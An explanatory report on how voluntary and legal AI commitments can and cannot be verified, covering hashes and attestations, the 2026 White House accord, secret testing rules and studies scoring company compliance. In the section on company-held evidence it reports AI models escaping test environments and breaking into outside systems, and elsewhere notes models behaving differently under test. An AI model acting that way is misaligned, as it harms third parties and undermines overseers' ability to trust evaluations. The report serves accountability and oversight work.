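# The gap between AI policy commitments and the technical means of verifying them

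## What does it mean to verify an AI commitment?

An AI commitment is a public promise by a company or government to do, or not do, something involving artificial intelligence. For example, a company might promise to test each new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, or two governments might promise each other to keep people in charge of weapons. Verifying a commitment means determining whether the party that made it is keeping it, using evidence that does not depend only on that party's word.

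One difficulty in verifying an AI commitment is that much of the evidence stays inside the company that made it. An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. A developer sets the weights by training the model, which involves running enormous amounts of text and other data through thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The developer then serves the model, which means running copies in data centres and sending answers back to users. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, mostly keep theirs in-house, along with their training records, full test results and usage records.

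### Who makes the commitments, and what backs them

Some commitments are policies that a company sets for itself. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as "the voluntary framework we use to mitigate catastrophic risks from AI systems". Anthropic writes the policy and can change it. Version 3.0 appeared in February 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect that July. If the company breaks the policy, the main penalty is damage to its reputation.

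Companies also make legally non-binding pledges to governments. For example, six AI companies signed a safety accord at the White House in September 2026 that President Trump called morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

Governments can enforce statutes and the regulations they issue under them. One such regulation, China's Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, applies to companies that offer a generative AI service to the public in mainland China and lets regulators inspect training data and algorithms, as the analyst Poe Zhao explained in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. In its AI Safety Governance Framework, a Chinese standards committee also asks developers to validate safety during training. The framework is only guidance, so whether a duty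 is binding on a Chinese developer depends on which of the two documents it comes from.

States also make commitments to each other. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that President Trump and President Xi agreed in November 2026 that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how the agreement will work in practice (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Other agreements are formal treaties. In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted the first legally binding international treaty on AI (TRT World, *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*).

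A legally binding commitment is harder to enforce between states than within one. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) notes that no outside authority can force a state to honour an arms control agreement. States rely mostly on reciprocity, where a state that cheats can expect the others to do the same. This makes verification more important, because a state that cannot see what its rival is doing may assume the worst and cheat first.

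Whether a commitment is legally binding doesn't determine whether it can be checked, though. A statute can be too vague for anyone to check, while a promise in a voluntary policy may be easy to check because it sets a clear deadline.

### Claims, evidence and verifiers

Anthropic's policy commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. This is a checkable claim, meaning one precise enough that named evidence, here the dates on the reports, would show it to be true or false. The policy also has a roadmap of safety goals, including launching ambitious research projects on security, which Anthropic describes as "no hard commitments". It says that falling short would reflect poorly on the company, but a missed goal would not break a promise.

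Evidence can be almost anything that bears on a claim, technical or not, such as a file, an automatic record, a power meter reading or an employee's testimony. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) found that many of the ideal technical methods are not yet feasible, but physical access, such as inspections of data centres, can often substitute for them.

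Evidence also needs an argument to connect it to the claim. Brundage and colleagues borrow a scheme for this from the nuclear, aviation and defence industries, where engineers set out a claim, the evidence for it and the reasoning that links the two. Any claim made without justification counts as an assumption. Suppose a company claims that its model will not help people make nerve agents, and offers a table of test results as evidence. The argument is that the test questions resemble what a real attacker would ask, and that the model tested is the one on sale. If the company justifies neither point, both are assumptions.

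The verifier, who weighs all this, might be a regulator, an auditor, a customer or a rival government. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, pair the verifier with a "prover", who tries to show compliance, perhaps falsely. They do not expect certainty, and suggest that a verifier might accept 90% confidence. Residual trust is whatever the verifier must still take on faith after checking all the evidence. For example, an inspector who reads a power meter in a data centre no longer has to trust the operator's electricity figures, but still has to trust the meter.

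Baker and colleagues also distinguish the ways a prover can cheat. For example, if a rule requires developers to test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, a developer could misreport how it trained a model, report the training truthfully but skip the test, or train another model in an undeclared data centre. A verifier can catch the first two by examining what the developer declared, but has to search for the undeclared data centre.

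Transparency is easy to confuse with verification. Brundage and colleagues define it as making information about a developer's operations or systems available to people inside and outside the organisation. A company that publishes a long safety report is being transparent, but readers still have to trust that the report is accurate. Companies also disclose more about some subjects than others. *An Overview of Technical AI Governance* (Bucknall, 2025) cites average scores from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford project that grades developers on what they disclose: 89% for their models' capabilities, 47% for risks, 31% for mitigations and 15% for impacts. These scores measure how much developers disclosed, so a false disclosure could score as well as a true one.

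Verification can also happen with very little publication. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many safety and security details should stay confidential, and that independent auditors can examine them in private and publish only their conclusions.

Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. Brundage and colleagues, in the 2026 paper, distinguish it from verification, which they define as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. For example, testing how well a model can write malicious software is evaluation, while confirming a company's figure for the computing power it used in training is verification. A verifier does both when it repeats a company's test to check the reported score, but being good at one does not make it good at the other. Baker and colleagues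 observe that someone with a perfect set of tests might have no way to run them without exposing the developer's secrets, or might not know about a hidden model that needed testing. Bucknall raises the more basic problem that outside testers need some way to confirm that the model they are testing is the one they think it is.

Enforcement follows verification and means penalising or stopping a party that has broken the rules. In nuclear non-proliferation, different bodies do the two jobs. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance and refers apparent breaches to states, mainly by reporting to the UN Security Council, as Baker and colleagues describe. A law can set heavy fines and still give the regulator no way to discover a breach.

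### Hashes, signatures and attestations

Most technical verification schemes depend on a few tools from cryptography. The simplest is the hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. With SHA-256, a widely used method, the fingerprint is always 256 bits long, whether the file holds one word or a trillion numbers. It is usually written as 64 digits and letters. The same file always gives the same hash, and a tiny change to the file gives a completely different one. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Two different files could share a hash, but the odds of two given files doing so by accident are about one in 10⁷⁷. The method also rests on the assumption that nobody can build such a pair on purpose.

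Suppose a company finishes testing a model on 1 March and publishes the SHA-256 hash of the weights file that day. Nobody can reconstruct the weights from the hash, so the company gives away no secrets. In June a regulator obtains a copy of the file that the company says it is using, computes its hash, and compares the result with the published one. If all 64 characters match, the regulator's copy is identical to the file the company hashed in March.

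If the two hashes differ, the file has changed, but the comparison cannot show how much. Retraining the model to be more dangerous and rounding its weights to save memory would both produce a mismatch. A match is not evidence that the company tested the file well, or at all. Only someone who has the file can run the check. A person who uses the model through a website can read the published hash but has nothing to compare it with.

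A hash also does not show who published it, so the company can add a digital signature. The company generates two linked numbers, a secret key that it keeps to itself and a public key that it publishes. A program combines the hash with the secret key to produce the signature, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature belongs to that hash. If someone changes even one character of the hash, the check fails. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed the file's hash, but it does not show that the signer was honest or that the key was not stolen.

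An attestation is a signed statement that a given thing has a given property. For example, a testing laboratory might sign a statement that the file with a certain hash scored below a danger threshold on a named test on 1 March. The hash identifies the exact file, and the signature shows that the statement came from the laboratory. People, organisations and some chips can make attestations. Such a chip computes the hash of the software it loads and signs the result with a secret key built in by the manufacturer. Someone far away can then learn what the machine loaded without relying on its owner, but they must still trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has tampered with the chip.

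### One claim in six parts

A frontier developer might say that "the model now serving users is the one that passed the safety tests, and it is being monitored". A verifier would have to split this statement into parts, because different parts need different evidence and because the statement depends on unstated assumptions.

- (a) **The model that the company serves is the model that it tested.** Developers update their models, compress them to run more cheaply, and change the instructions and filters around them. The word "now" makes this part harder, since a finding that was accurate when an auditor made it can become misleading within days or weeks, as Brundage and colleagues warn in the 2026 paper.
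- (b) **The company ran the tests on that model and got the results that it reported.** It might have tested an earlier version, or run the tests several times and published the best score.
- (c) **The company trained the model with the data and computing power that it declared.** The statement does not mention training, but the test results depend on it. If the test questions were in the training data, a high score may reflect memory more than ability. Some rules also use computing power to decide which models need testing in the first place.
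- (d) **The monitoring was on.** Monitoring could mean software that scans every conversation for misuse, or a few employees who read a sample. Whichever the company meant, the verifier needs to know whether it was running at the time in question.
- (e) **The tests measure what matters.** A model can pass a test that has little to do with the danger people care about. Baker and colleagues make the same point about rules: even solid proof that a model scored below some limit leaves open whether the limit addresses the policy concern behind it.
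- (f) **The model's outputs carry a mark that identifies them as AI-generated.** This is a separate promise, but governments often want it alongside the others. The Council of Europe treaty, for instance, includes identifying AI-generated content among its requirements for transparency and oversight. It also concerns what happens to text and images after they leave the company's servers, where the company's own monitoring no longer reaches.

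Strong evidence for one part does not make up for weak evidence for another. Baker and colleagues reason that the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance of catching it at the weakest point, because a party that wants to cheat will choose that point. A company could prove that it serves exactly the file it tested, but users would be no safer if the tests were poor or somebody had turned off the monitoring.

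## Why are high-level governance statements hard to check?

President Trump and six AI companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*), so the accord also covers today's models. The companies' promises are sensible, but the wording gives outsiders very little to check.

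### What the companies signed

Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* printed most of the text. The accord sets out four "layers of controls and audits", under which each company should:

1. monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models (alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer wants) in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
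2. give an internal team the job of checking that the controls operate as intended and that someone fixes any problems;
3. bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls operate as intended;
4. have an independent committee of its board oversee this work and receive the reports.

Connor Martin used to negotiate binding agreements with companies as deputy director of CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. Martin holds the accord to the same standard in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The companies write that they "believe" each of them "should" implement the four layers, and Martin objects that both words are unfalsifiable. A company could believe it should implement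 the layers and still do nothing. The companies use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

This reading is a little harsh, because near the end of the accord the companies add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". But "this" refers to the four layers, so the commitment is only as precise as they are.

An analysis in the National Law Review points out that the accord has no rules on who qualifies as an auditor, what makes one independent, how it should test, what it should report or whether anyone must publish the results. No agency supervises the companies, and they face no penalty for failing to meet their commitments. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies also did not agree on a single testing method. *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) concludes that the companies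 remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

The phrase "operating as intended", which appears in both the second and third layers, gives the company more freedom, because the company decides what it intends. Suppose a company sets up a filter to catch half of all requests for help with malicious software, and the filter catches half. An honest auditor would have to report that the filter is operating as intended, and neither layer requires anyone to ask whether half is enough.

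### The December deadlines

The accord had no dates until the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December 2026. CNA (2026) reported the White House's wording, and Stan (2026) listed five items in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*. The last two columns of the table below give the evidence that would settle each item and what would still be unknown.

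| Deadline | Commitment | Evidence that would settle it | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Staff records | Whether the team can stop a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | A signed contract, or the auditor's confirmation | What the auditor can see |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The announcement | Whether the controls will work |
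| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | A dated document | Whether the minimum is high enough |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Minutes of the meeting | What the committee will do about problems |

Anyone who sees the contract can confirm that a company has hired an auditor, but no one can yet check whether the company's controls are adequate, because a verifier would first need to know what the controls must achieve and how to measure it. The minimum standards are internal, so each company can write its own, and a company that wrote very weak ones by 31 January would still meet the deadline. The auditors' findings may eventually help, but Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

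Some of the new wording is also vague. The companies only "aim" to have the board committee meet, so a company whose committee never met could say that it had tried. The auditor's job has become less clear since September, when it was to assess whether the controls operate as intended. In December it was to "monitor model safety", which could mean anything from reading a quarterly report to watching the models run.

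### Undefined terms

Many other governance statements share the accord's weaknesses, the most obvious of which is vague language. Luiza Jarovsky, an AI governance specialist, noted that the accord doesn't define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or propose a way to measure them, according to Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. If a company and its critics disagree about whether its controls are robust, evidence may not settle the argument, because they may mean different things by "robust."

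Legal requirements can also be hard to check. The EU's AI Act, the main European law on AI, states that the data behind high-risk systems should have "appropriate statistical properties", with attention to possible biases. *Position* (Reuel, Soder et al., 2024) points out that checking for bias requires a definition of fairness, and no definition is universally accepted.

Definitions of fairness can also conflict. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified. A hiring system that picks exactly the qualified people makes no mistakes, but it selects 60% of the men and 40% of the women. A system that picks 50 from each group selects them at equal rates, but it turns away at least 10 qualified men and accepts at least 10 unqualified women. Each system is fair by one common definition and unfair by the other. If a rule requires fairness without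 defining it, a company using either system can claim to comply.

### Evidence that only the company holds

Even a precise claim is hard to check when the company making it has all the evidence. The accord's line about hacking followed several incidents at signatory companies. By late September, according to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed testing incidents.

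The public learned of Anthropic's cases from Anthropic. The count was three in early August (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*) and four by the end of September. To know whether four is the full number, readers have to rely on the company to have looked for such cases and reported all of them. This creates a bad incentive, since a company that searches its records carefully may look worse than one that doesn't search at all.

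Nobody outside the developer has a second set of records for most of what the accord covers, such as how a model behaved during training. Break-ins can be an exception. OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in July 2026. A company that suffers a break-in often has its own server records, which an investigator could compare with the attacker's.

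### Promises that something will never happen

A promise that models "do not hack" covers every run of every model, so no number of clean tests can prove it, although one recorded break-in would disprove it.

How much a clean test record can establish depends on the number of tasks. Let *p* be the chance that a model tries to break into something during any one task. If the tasks are independent, the chance that it behaves well on *n* tasks in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A cautious tester can ask how large *p* would have to be for a clean record to have only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives *p* close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

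If a model behaves well on 10,000 test tasks, the tester can be 95% confident that it misbehaves on no more than 3 tasks in 10,000. If customers give the model a million tasks a day, that result is still compatible with 300 attempted break-ins every day. To lower the limit to one in a million, the tester would need about three million tasks with no misbehavior. More testing can lower the limit further but can't bring it to zero.

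The calculation also assumes that the test tasks resemble what customers will ask for and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. If either assumption is wrong, the true rate could be much higher than the limit.

### Models that change after the check

The statement "our model passed the safety tests" doesn't include the date of the tests, and the model may change after them. Forlini reported that in June 2026 the US government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models off the market by putting them under export controls, then worked with the company to strengthen their security before they returned. Any security test from before that work describes versions that Anthropic no longer offers.

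New models also arrive faster than a long audit could finish. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026. According to Nautilus, by the end of September the company had built GPT-6.1 Astra and announced that it would not release the model because of safety concerns. A three-month audit of GPT-5.6 that began on its release date would have ended after OpenAI had built the newer model.

Testing a model again after release helps with this. Several US developers have agreements with the government that allow evaluations before release and further assessments afterwards, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Naming the version and the date also helps. A statement such as "Version 5.6 passed on 1 July" stays true whatever the company does next, although it becomes less useful as customers move to other versions.

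### Secrecy, and a rule that outsiders cannot read

Companies and governments sometimes have good reasons to keep evidence secret. Publishing a developer's full results on making malicious software might help criminals. If a government published its test questions, developers could train their models on the answers. An auditor can still check such material in private.

The US government has gone further and kept a rule itself secret. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The order covers only models above a set threshold of ability. According to Just Security, it directs the National Security Agency, with other agencies, to set that threshold and to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for measuring models' cyber abilities. The threshold is also classified,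 according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

The order also called for a framework for how the reviews would work. On 3 August the administration announced that it had finished the framework on time, but it did not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them, Fortune (2026) reported. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft in late July and sent in edits. On 4 August officials discussed the framework with AI companies at the White House but did not plan to make the details public, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). Forlini could not establish whether the text was final, despite the announcement the day before.

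Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI companies were also unhappy.

Without the framework's text, outsiders can't check even simple statements about it. If a company says it followed the framework, outsiders don't know what that involves. If it says a model didn't need a review because it fell below the threshold, they don't know where the threshold is. Officials can check both statements, so the public has to trust the officials as well as the company. Forlini suggested national security as one possible reason for the secrecy. That may justify hiding the test questions, but it is harder to see why it would justify hiding the whole procedure, since the procedure could be published without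 the questions.

### Missing measurement methods

Sometimes a rule is public, its terms are clear and the company is willing to open its records, but nobody knows how to take the required measurement. Reuel and colleagues looked for such cases in a 2024 paper. In four areas, they compared what researchers could do at the time with the requirements of the EU's AI Act, two US documents (the 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI) and two Chinese regulations (on recommendation algorithms and on synthetic media).

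The US blueprint states that people should have a say in how others use data about them. But developers often did not disclose what data they had trained on, and outsiders without access to a model's internal workings had few ways to find out. The EU has since drawn up a Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which most leading developers have agreed to sign. However, according to thezvi's *The Week in AI Governance*, xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the rest, especially on copyright, and Meta refused to sign any of it.

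The AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when they train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Biden's order also required developers to report large models. Reuel and colleagues found no method to verify whether someone was training a large model, so both rules relied on developers to report themselves. The US requirement ended when Trump scrapped the order on his first day back in office, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*. The June 2026 order is based on a model's cyber abilities rather than the computing power used to train it.

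All three governments wanted developers to evaluate their models for risks. Reuel and colleagues found no agreement on how to do this comprehensively and reliably, and a review they cite concluded that no evaluations existed for a wide range of risks. Government testers now have better access to models. By May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, Axios reported. Testers can use this access to run the tests they have, but they can't determine from access alone whether those tests measure the right thing.

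The last area was outputs, the text, images and other content that models produce. Biden's order called for standards for labelling AI-generated content. Researchers had made progress on watermarks, hidden marks that a program can detect, but AI-generated content without a watermark was difficult to detect. The Chinese rules required recommendation services to "actively transmit positive energy", but no method could guarantee that a system would keep to a given set of values. In the US, Biden's order is no longer in force, and none of the four layers in the 2026 accord mentions marking AI-generated content.

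The paper gives examples but does not count how many rules had such a gap. It also calls for more technical research, which is a reason to choose striking cases. Still, the examples come from binding laws as well as loose statements of principle, so the problem was not limited to badly written pledges.

Reuel and colleagues also argue that governments lack people who can judge technical evidence. They cite 2017 figures showing that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs in the US went to work for the government, while more than 65% went to companies. They compare this to the Boeing 737 crashes, where engineers at the US aviation regulator did not fully understand a piece of flight software. The regulator wrongly classed it as low-risk and so did not examine it more closely.

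### Rewriting one sentence of the accord

One way to make the accord checkable is to start with the line on hacking, under which each company should ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The numbers and dates below are illustrative.

The word "should" has to go first, and the promise needs a named company and a date:

> From 1 February 2027, Company X will ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.

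Now someone has made a promise, but nobody can say what "unintended" covers. One solution is for the company to write down, before each task begins, which computer systems the model may use. Any attempt to connect to another system then counts as unintended, whatever the company says about it afterwards:

> From 1 February 2027, Company X's models will not try to connect to any system outside the written list for their task.

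This is still a promise about every task the model will ever perform. To make it testable, the company needs a metric and a threshold. The metric could be the share of tasks in which the model makes at least one forbidden attempt, and the threshold could be 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, 30,000 tasks without a forbidden attempt would give 95% confidence that the true rate is below the threshold.

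The evidence should come from something that the model can't alter, such as the records of a firewall, a device that controls which connections leave a network. The verifier could be an outside auditor who chooses the tasks, so that the company can't pick easy ones. The auditor also needs to publish the hash of the model's weights, which ties the result to one exact file. The full claim is now:

> Before Company X releases any model after 1 February 2027, an outside auditor will give the model 30,000 tasks in a closed test network. For each task, the firewall's records will show no attempt to connect to a system that is not on the written list for that task. Before the release, the auditor will publish the result and the hash of the model's weights.

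If the auditor finds one forbidden attempt, or publishes nothing, the company has broken its promise. But the new version of the promise covers much less than the original. The original applied during training and deployment, while the new version applies only to a single test before release. It also misses any harm a model does on systems it has permission to use. For example, a model with access to a company's email server could read the chief executive's private messages and still pass.

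The new promise also sounds weaker than "do not hack." If customers gave the model a million tasks a day, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would allow 100 forbidden attempts daily, and a company might not want to admit that in public. The original wording didn't rule out those attempts either, but it didn't put a number on them.

A precise rule is also easier to game. Company X could write very long lists of permitted systems, or train its models on tasks like the auditor's until they behaved well on those tasks but not on others. The vaguer wording at least covers tricks nobody has thought of yet. The National Law Review analysis suggests that a general duty to have effective controls may stay useful for longer than a detailed one.

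The rewritten sentence would meet only part of the standard that Martin, at the Council on Foreign Relations, took from CFIUS. An auditor could verify it, but nobody could enforce it unless a law or contract set a penalty. Its effectiveness would depend on how closely the 30,000 tasks matched what customers and attackers do with the model.

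## What have outsiders found when they tried to check?

Nobody has had time to score the 2026 accord yet, but AI companies have made similar promises before. In July 2023 seven of them agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House, then under President Biden. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to:

1. test their models by having staff and outsiders attack them (red-teaming);
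2. share information about risks with each other and with governments;
3. protect the weights of proprietary and unreleased models;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. help people tell when audio or images are AI-generated;
6. report publicly on what their models can and can't do;
7. research the risks that AI poses to society;
8. support work on problems like climate change and cancer, and teach the public about AI.

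### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. The commitments were too vague to score as written, so the researchers turned phrases from them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The commitment on weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, has a programme to detect insider threats (such as an employee who might steal the weights), and limits access to staff who need it.

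Some indicators were still vague, so the researchers also had to decide what would count as a yes. One indicator was whether a company empowers its trust and safety team, the staff who deal with misuse. Only Google and Inflection earned the point, which required a company to identify such a team publicly and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act on risks.

A company got one point for an indicator if its own public documents contained enough evidence, and zero otherwise. The researchers read blog posts, technical reports, policies and other documents available by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and news reports. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements.

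The two scorers agreed 75.6% of the time. Two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time, so the scores depended a good deal on judgement. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the commitments' ambiguous wording.

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though it had signed only about five months before the cut-off. The average was 52% in an earlier version by Wang and colleagues, but in the published version it is 54% in the summary and 53.3% in the results.

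The companies did worst on protecting their model weights. This is one of the more important commitments, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. The average score was 17%, with the companies earning 8 of a possible 48 points between them, and 11 of the 16 got zero. The 22.9% average in one passage of the published version can't be right, because only five companies scored anything and none got full marks, so together they could have earned at most 10 points, or 20.8%.

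The highest average score, 92%, was for marking AI-generated audio and images. Fourteen companies got full scores, but many of them didn't make audio or image models and so had nothing to mark. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%. They earned points for describing a method, without having to show that the marks survive when files are copied and edited.

### Silence and failure

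The 11 companies that scored zero for protecting their weights may still have protected them. They scored zero because the researchers didn't find enough public evidence, and only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything. A company might have an excellent programme for catching insiders and keep quiet about it so that insiders don't learn how it works. Anthropic was the only company that disclosed having such a programme.

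Security doesn't justify complete silence, though. Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company earned each of the three points on weights, so the others could probably have disclosed more without helping thieves. Some of the zeros may also come from the commitments, which were much the same for all 16 companies, including some that largely don't develop models and so have few weights to protect.

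A point can also be misleading, because the researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company also did something that undermined them. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though its platforms use end-to-end encryption, which makes child sexual exploitation there impossible to detect.

Outside assessments of OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding flaws, have differed. In 2024 Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that the programme excluded problems with OpenAI's models, which the commitment was supposed to cover. A few months later, Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks on bounties. OpenAI may have changed the programme in between, or the two assessments may have read the commitment differently. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent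 researcher, told Transformer that even a bounty excluding many model problems "arguably complies".

Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments. The companies made public promises to the White House, but nobody set up a way to monitor their later actions or report them to the public. The researchers recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would be enough, fit each company's business, and require a public report, perhaps six months after signing. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists all its voluntary commitments beside the actions it has taken on each, but note that the page doesn't prove those actions are sufficient.

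### Election promises

A reporting requirement helps only if companies comply, and many don't. In February 2024, 27 AI companies and social media platforms signed an accord at the Munich Security Conference to limit deceptive AI-generated content in elections. One of its eight commitments was to be transparent with the public.

A year later the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, looked at what the signatories had reported. Its *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) found that 85% of the companies gave some information in response to a letter from US Senator Mark Warner in May 2024. Fewer than half posted an update on the accord's website when invited to that September, and only 12 answered a request from the institute in December. Those that responded addressed an average of 66.4% of the commitments.

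In *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the Brennan Center rated each commitment as met, partly met, or not met. According to its method notes, it accepted everything the companies wrote as true. It also rated a commitment as not met when a company had provided no information, and 65.5% of those ratings went to companies that hadn't sent a report.

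The ratings therefore partly measure how well companies write reports. When Google told Warner that it had put €25 million into media literacy education, among other things, the institute rated its commitment to educate the public as met. In its update for the accord's website, Google mentioned only that it supported media literacy efforts, and the institute rated the same commitment as partly met.

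Other replies were even vaguer. X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to attempts to manipulate the platform, without describing anything they did. Schrantz (2025), replying to the institute for Amazon, described the company's security certifications, red-teaming and watermarks but didn't mention elections.

The Brennan Center concluded that outsiders often couldn't verify even the detailed replies, because the accord had no agreed measures of progress and no provision for independent audits. It suggested that the signatories of any future accord pay into a common fund for auditors, overseen by a board of independent experts.

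### Safety frameworks and transparency scores

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which cover risk management, accountability and transparency. Twelve AI companies went on to publish safety frameworks, the same kind of document as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded all twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and how it decides who is responsible, and draw on practice in older industries like aviation and nuclear power.

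The frameworks scored poorly, which the researchers concede may be natural for such a young field. More seriously for verification, many commitments were too vague for readers to predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its word. The study graded the written frameworks, so even a perfect score would show only that a company had a good plan.

Some researchers score companies on what they disclose rather than on their promises. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the latest edition of the Stanford project, gives companies an average of 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. Stanford University (2025) groups the 13 companies into three clusters that average around 75, 35 and 15.

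The fall in scores may exaggerate how much more secretive companies became. Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31, but Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, cautions that the index changed its criteria in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy, so a company could have lost points while publishing the same information as before. They also scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and DeepSeek.

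The rankings also depend on what a study measures. IBM had the highest transparency score, but Wang and colleagues gave it only 53% overall and nothing for protecting its model weights. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were among the top six for the White House commitments but in the middle of the transparency index. Neither study tested any models, so neither ranking is a good guide to which company has the safest ones.

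### New York City's hiring law

A law can force companies to publish evidence they would otherwise keep private. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, was the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). Its main requirements are that employers who use an automated tool to screen candidates hire an independent auditor every year to check the tool for bias, post a summary of the results on their websites, and tell candidates about the tool (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026).

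The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. The usual measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. A tool that picks 60% of men and 40% of women has an impact ratio of 0.67 for women. As a rule of thumb, US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. None of the three duties sets a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a bad result and still comply.

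Consumer Reports' *NYC Algorithmic Transparency Law is Falling Short of Its Goals* describes a study of 267 employers in which researchers found 14 audit reports and 12 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law. Some probably don't use automated hiring tools, and the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule human judgement. As with the White House commitments, a job applicant or other outsider looking at a company's website can't tell whether the company has done something wrong or has nothing to report.

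The audits that employers posted may not be typical. Most showed ratios above the rule of thumb, while other research suggested that many hiring tools fall below it. The researchers suspected that employers were withholding unfavourable audits. A published audit showing bias could help a rejected candidate sue, so a company's lawyers might advise that ignoring the law was less risky than obeying it. Metaxa and co-authors (2025) tried to collect every public audit up to early November 2024. They found 116, and had great difficulty locating them and extracting the figures.

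Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city agency responsible for the law. The agency had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems.

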